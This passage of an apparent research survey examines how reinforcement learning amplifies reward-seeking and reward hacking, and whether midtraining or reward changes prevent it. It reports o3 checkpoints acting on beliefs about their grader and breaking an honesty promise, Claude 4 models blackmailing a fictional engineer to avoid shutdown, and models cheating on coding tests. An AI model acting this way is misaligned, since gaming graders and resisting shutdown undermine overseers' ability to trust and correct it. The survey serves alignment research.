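so the trait's share rises from 10% to about 10.17% in one step. The scoring rule doesn't need to mention the trait. The trait becomes more common because it tends to occur in successful responses, which is the hitchhiking in the paper's title.

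Transmission is zero if a fixed judge identifies the trait from the text alone, because the same text always gets the same verdict. It can matter when the trait is something inside the network. After an update, the model might write the same program as before but now represent the grader while writing it, which someone reading only the responses would miss. If this change happened in 1% of the rollouts that had lacked the trait, it would add about 0.9 points, five times as much as selection did.

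The paper tested the equation on internal features of a model during GRPO training on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many simpler patterns. One experiment held the features of each response fixed, which left only selection. Over 20 training steps, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction it moved, but the size and course of the change varied.

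This is modest evidence that selection can be forecast in the short term. The experiment didn't require anyone to know what the features meant, so it provides little evidence about motives. The equation only divides a change into parts, and it always balances when all the terms come from the same completed update. The test is therefore whether measurements taken beforehand predict later changes.

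The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts such a forecast from a model that has finished SFT. For each behaviour, it calculates

Δθ = κη × π × *Ā*

where π is the share of rollouts with the behaviour, *Ā* is their average advantage, and κη is a constant fitted to a single run. The result, Δθ, is the change in the logarithm of the behaviour's weight in each batch. This is the same product of probability and advantage that governs the softmax update. A behaviour in 2% of rollouts with an average advantage of 0.5 gets as strong a push as one in 20% of rollouts with an advantage of 0.05.

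The report found that alignment-relevant behaviours were already visible after SFT, but that reinforcement learning could greatly change their frequency. Combining frequency with advantage predicted these changes better than frequency alone. *SimHack* similarly found that the initial hacking rate was not enough to predict the onset of hacking.

### Opposed beliefs in o3

To test any of this on reward-seeking, researchers need a way to detect it when the behaviour looks fine. A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals it, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning that belief. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead change what the model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

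In one experiment, two copies of the same model are fine-tuned on synthetic documents with opposite claims. The first copy's documents state that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents state the reverse. Both copies then get the same programming tasks. If the first copy writes more list comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences, and if it writes fewer, it is following the users'.

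The opposition between the two parties matters because, according to OpenAI's account, documents that only praised list comprehensions might make the model use them just by reminding it of them. The researchers also used OpenAI's leadership as an opposing party, and an invented EU regulation as a control that the model had little reason to care about.

The claims appeared in training documents rather than in the prompt because many were implausible. A model told in a prompt that OpenAI's leadership insists on ordinary loops might not believe it, or might recognise that it was being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's style.

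The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the EU, the checkpoints' preferences changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the trend arose simply because later checkpoints learned the documents better.

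Another test gave the model a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second at the earlier checkpoint, and almost 70 times as high at the late checkpoint.

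The late model broke promises about as often before reading the documents as after, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to break them. Believing that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. The late model could therefore look very honest in any test where it expected honesty to score well, which is worrying for anyone who relies on such tests.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two versions of GPT-OSS 120B. In the released version, opposite beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points. In a version that other researchers had trained to reward hack, the shift was 86 points. Training on hacks therefore seems to have strengthened a more general tendency to act on beliefs about the grader, although the released model already had a good deal of it.

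These results are strong evidence that o3 became more sensitive to beliefs about its grader during this run, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers followed one run and didn't compare it with one on less varied tasks, so the experiment doesn't test the toy scaling law. Later checkpoints may also have understood better what a grader is, so part of the change may be in knowledge rather than inclination. The tests with other parties don't rule this out, because they don't involve a grader.

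### Why didn't it happen in Olmo 3?

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), a LessWrong post, tried the method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The work was a project for a training course, but vigji released the code, documents and test outputs, so others can check the result.

One possible explanation for the difference is that Olmo 3 went through SFT and preference tuning before reinforcement learning, which may have left little reward-seeking to amplify. Some indirect evidence comes from *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, which measured how often the model mentioned that it might be taking a test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially with SFT, fell sharply with preference tuning and rose again with reinforcement learning. A model that rarely thinks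 about being tested probably gives training fewer chances to reward such thoughts, although noticing a test is not the same as trying to please a grader.

The amount of reinforcement learning may also matter. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, which differs from its predecessor mainly in having had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, mentioned tests roughly twice as often. OpenAI's run was probably larger than Olmo 3's and may have covered more varied tasks. Either difference could favour reward-seeking.

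The measurement could also explain the null result. Olmo 3 is a weaker model than o3, and may have learned the claims in the documents without connecting them to its own work. The fine-tuning produced adapters (small sets of added weights), which may have instilled the beliefs less firmly than OpenAI's training did. Even in o3, the effect varied between evaluations, so a smaller replication could miss a weak effect.

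Two days after the Olmo 3 result, Meinke, one of the researchers behind the o3 study, wrote that models now become reward-seeking fairly consistently. The evidence for this is stronger for the leading companies' models than for models in general. Højmark and colleagues cite early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check, so the tendency isn't limited to OpenAI's models. But the Olmo 3 result suggests that a standard sequence of SFT, preference tuning and RLVR does not always produce measurable reward-seeking.

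The toy scaling law is consistent with both results. It would predict little growth in Olmo 3 if the initial propensity was lower, the skill gap was smaller or the tasks were less varied. But nobody chose between these explanations before the experiment, so the result is only weak evidence for the theory. A better test would be to measure the four quantities in one model, predict the outcome for several sets of tasks, and then run the training.

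### Rare traits that transfer well

If the theory is roughly right, a low starting rate is least reassuring for traits that transfer well. In the toy example with a starting propensity of 0.1%, a pilot run on 18 tasks would raise reward-seeking to only about 0.11%, while the full run on 244 tasks would raise it to 50%. A developer who sampled the starting model and then ran the pilot would have seen almost no reward-seeking either time.

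Small reference runs are therefore most useful when their range of tasks is similar to the full run's. *SimHack*'s reference runs shared their prompts with the runs it predicted, so its success doesn't show what happens when a developer adds hundreds of new kinds of task.

Developers could also measure transfer directly by training briefly on one kind of task and checking whether a trait becomes more common on others. Combining this measurement with the trait's average advantage would give a better forecast than the trait's frequency alone. The forecast could still miss a trait whose advantage appears later. For example, if reward-seeking starts with the same success rate as ordinary work but improves faster, a forecast based on its initial advantage will predict no change.

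The hardest part is measuring a rare motive. If a model acts on its beliefs about the grader in only 0.1% of rollouts, two copies with opposite beliefs will differ in behaviour by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The promise test used about 300 samples per condition, far too few to detect such a difference. The method is better suited to tracking reward-seeking across checkpoints once it is common enough to measure.

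## Can a better starting model keep bad behaviour from taking hold?

Developers may struggle to measure a rare motive before reinforcement learning, but they might be able to make it rarer by changing the text or demonstrations the model trains on first. Midtraining on suitable text has helped Llama learn more from reinforcement learning in mathematics, and several groups have tried similar methods for safety. These methods clearly change how a model behaves before reinforcement learning, but there is less evidence that the change lasts through a long run, especially one that rewards bad behaviour more than good.

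### Reading about well-behaved AI

The web contains plenty of text about AI systems that lie or seize power, from science fiction to safety research. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model learns such behaviour from text about it. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents about AI and hostile machines, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and acted badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

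The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between a good and a bad action in a situation such as an impending shutdown. Some questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the rest from a textbook. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
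| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The two answers appeared in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would choose the bad action 50% of the time. The model trained on ordinary text was close to that. The results are therefore weak evidence that web text makes models prefer bad actions, but strong evidence that examples of good behaviour can make them prefer good ones. The synthetic documents covered only the situations in the article questions, but the model trained on them applied the preference to other situations too.

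All four versions then went through SFT and preference tuning. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the version trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on outcomes, which they list as a limitation. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment when they later fine-tuned the model on harmful data.

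The good examples lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding them only near the end of base training made the loss smaller and worked almost as well. After post-training, the model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time when the examples appeared only in the last 1% of base training, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

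### Does the benefit survive reinforcement learning?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment that included the missing stage. The researchers took three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and gave the third neither set. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

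On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On most of the chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored similarly, and at least as high as the copy trained on neither. The researchers suggest that any training on text about misalignment may have made the subject more prominent in the model. In agent tests, including coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

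Outside the original questions, further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the choice of documents, and it improved behaviour on most chat tests. The documents' benefit faded, but reinforcement learning did not make the model worse overall. OpenAI tested only one kind of document and notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

Anthropic reported a more lasting effect two months later. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this behaviour came mainly from pretraining. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of chat and had not covered agents that use tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and act as an AI in such a story might. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved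 more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

To change these expectations, the team trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. They added fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

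Explaining the reasons for good behaviour also helped. When the researchers fine-tuned Claude on examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%. The most efficient data showed Claude advising users on their own ethical dilemmas. With 3 million tokens of this advice, the model did as well on the tests as with about 85 million tokens of the temptation scenarios, and better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

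The team then applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions trained on the constitution documents behaved better before the run and kept their advantage throughout it. However, the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's run rewarded correct answers to technical problems. The two experiments also used different documents and fine-tuning data, so it is unclear which difference explains why the benefit lasted in the Claude experiment and faded in OpenAI's.

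Kutasov and colleagues also say they do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in environments that encourage it. Their results show that a better starting model can correct bad behaviour inherited from pretraining, but not that it can resist learning new bad behaviour when training rewards it.

Developers could also try to improve the starting model by removing bad examples from its SFT data. That worked in *Countdown-Code*, where the researchers could identify every cheat with certainty. Removing broader traits is harder. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini had acquired during SFT, including a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the prompts and their responses did not remove this tendency, but replacing the responses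 with another model's did. Apparently, responses that look harmless can still pass on a trait of the model that wrote them.

### Geodesic's tests on a larger model

Geodesic Research, which produced *Alignment Pretraining*, now focuses on what happens when reinforcement learning pushes models towards bad behaviour. It hypothesises that long runs aimed at improving capabilities may be the most important source of misalignment, and that the damage may be hard to undo. It therefore wants to build starting models that don't try misaligned strategies. If a model does try them, it should be slow to learn them and should not carry them over to new situations.

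Geodesic plans to test this mainly on Nemotron 3 Super, an open 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia that is roughly as capable as o4-mini. The researchers will give copies of the model different midtraining and SFT data, then train them with reinforcement learning on agentic tasks like those companies use. They will compare how well each method prevents early forms of training-gaming, in which a model behaves well only because it expects training to reward it. This would fill a gap left by *Teaching Claude Why*, which, Geodesic points out, did not include reinforcement learning designed to undermine the starting model and did not give enough detail for others to repeat the work.

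Geodesic Research acknowledges that replications of alignment pretraining, its earlier method, have already found the benefit degrading, and that the method is not a universal solution once a model goes through a company's full post-training. In its earlier funding request, the organisation listed two likely ways for the project to fail, one of which was that its first results would not hold for larger models and more realistic tests. The posts that Tice, one of its founders, had published by late November 2026 describe the planned comparison but give no results.

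*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment on the same model. It builds on inoculation prompting, Anthropic's method of telling a model during training that hacking is acceptable. The researchers tried to prepare the model for this earlier, during midtraining. They invented a new token to mark a "quarantine" mode, and had the model read 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems behave badly in this mode and well everywhere else. They then trained the model on bad behaviour with the token in its prompt, and tested it without the token.

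The main reinforcement learning experiment used GRPO to reward the model for giving dangerous advice. Without protection, the model came to give such advice almost every time and also behaved badly in unrelated tests. When the midtraining documents covered several kinds of bad behaviour, misalignment outside quarantine mode stayed close to zero in every run. Documents that covered only one kind slowed the spread of misalignment but did not prevent it. Inoculation prompting was less consistent than the broader documents and failed in at least one run.

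This is unusually direct evidence that midtraining can influence what a model learns from a harmful reward. But the model still learned to give dangerous advice in quarantine mode, so the method contained the behaviour instead of preventing it. Containment was also unreliable:

- When the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting worked better. Adding similar instructions to the test questions brought back some of the bad behaviour.
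- In models trained with SFT, writing "quarantine mode" in ordinary words raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%.
- Six times as much midtraining data gave worse results than 300 million tokens.
- In SFT experiments on other Nemotron models, the method was not consistently effective at 30 billion parameters and had mixed results at 550 billion.

The researchers had tuned the method for the 120-billion-parameter model, so the failures at other sizes may partly reflect poor settings. Even so, a developer could not apply the method unchanged to a new model and expect it to work.

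### Rewarding good behaviour during the run

Developers can also keep the same starting model and change what reinforcement learning rewards. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. A comparison model had the same starting point and amount of computing power, but trained only on the usual data. Neither model had trained on synthetic documents about good behaviour beforehand.

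The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 tests that differed from its training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. A control run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. It produced no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they compared, so the gains came from the reward rather than from practising on those conversations alone.

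The benefit even spread from one subject to others. In another run, the added conversations were all about health, but the model became more honest about its reasoning and cheated less on programming tasks. On coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, its score for good behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400. That is a large improvement for so little data, but a score of 0.400 still allows for a lot of cheating.

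The researchers also tested whether the good behaviour would survive later training on bad medical advice. A model trained on beneficial traits lost 0.08 points on a general test of misalignment, while a model that had not gone through reinforcement learning lost 0.36. But the gap may not be due to the training on beneficial traits, because ordinary reinforcement learning might also make a model's behaviour harder to change.

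This approach still depends on the prior, because the model must sometimes behave well before training can reward good behaviour. Current models give honest and cautious answers often enough to meet this condition easily. Competition from other rewards is a harder problem. The experiment doesn't show whether 5% of the data would be enough if many of the tasks in the other 95% rewarded cheating.

### Prevention or delay?

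The argument for intervening early is that training can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears in a rollout. Removing a behaviour afterwards may also be harder than it looks. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, training on stricter tests almost eliminated hacking, but it quickly returned.

However, to have a 95% chance of getting through a run the size of R1-Zero's without a single hack, a model would need a hacking rate below about one in 100 million. The improvements reported so far are far smaller than that would require. Tice and colleagues reduced bad choices by a factor of five, and Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail by a factor of about three and a half. In Prime Intellect's experiment with hidden rewards, a fivefold drop in a word's starting rate only delayed its spread. Hacking a test is very different from using a rare word, but a fivefold reduction is more likely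 to delay a rewarded hack than to prevent it.

Leaving some knowledge out of pretraining might make some strategies much rarer. O'Brien, Tice and two other researchers pretrained models without text about how to subvert safety measures. According to Tice's summary, the models had much less knowledge of that subject but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. This approach would help most with strategies that are hard to invent. A model that can program could still find a simple flaw in a test by accident, as EleutherAI's models apparently did.

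The main objection to relying on the starting model is that a long enough run will find any strategy that scores higher. Geodesic Research's own toy model supports this, since a good start only delays the hack. But the delay may last until the end of a real run, or the honest approach may improve enough to remove the hack's advantage. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, after the same training on tasks that rewarded hacking, the model whose rules were grounded in values hacked far less often than the one with assigned rules. That is good evidence that preparation matters even when hacking is rewarded, though a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

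A better starting model should have its most lasting effect where a helpful motive and a worse one earn the same reward, because training can then preserve or even strengthen the model's initial tendency to be helpful. Rewarding beneficial traits helps only when a grader can tell them apart from worse ones. Where cheating scores higher, developers would still need to fix the scoring, because a better starting model doesn't remove the incentive to cheat.
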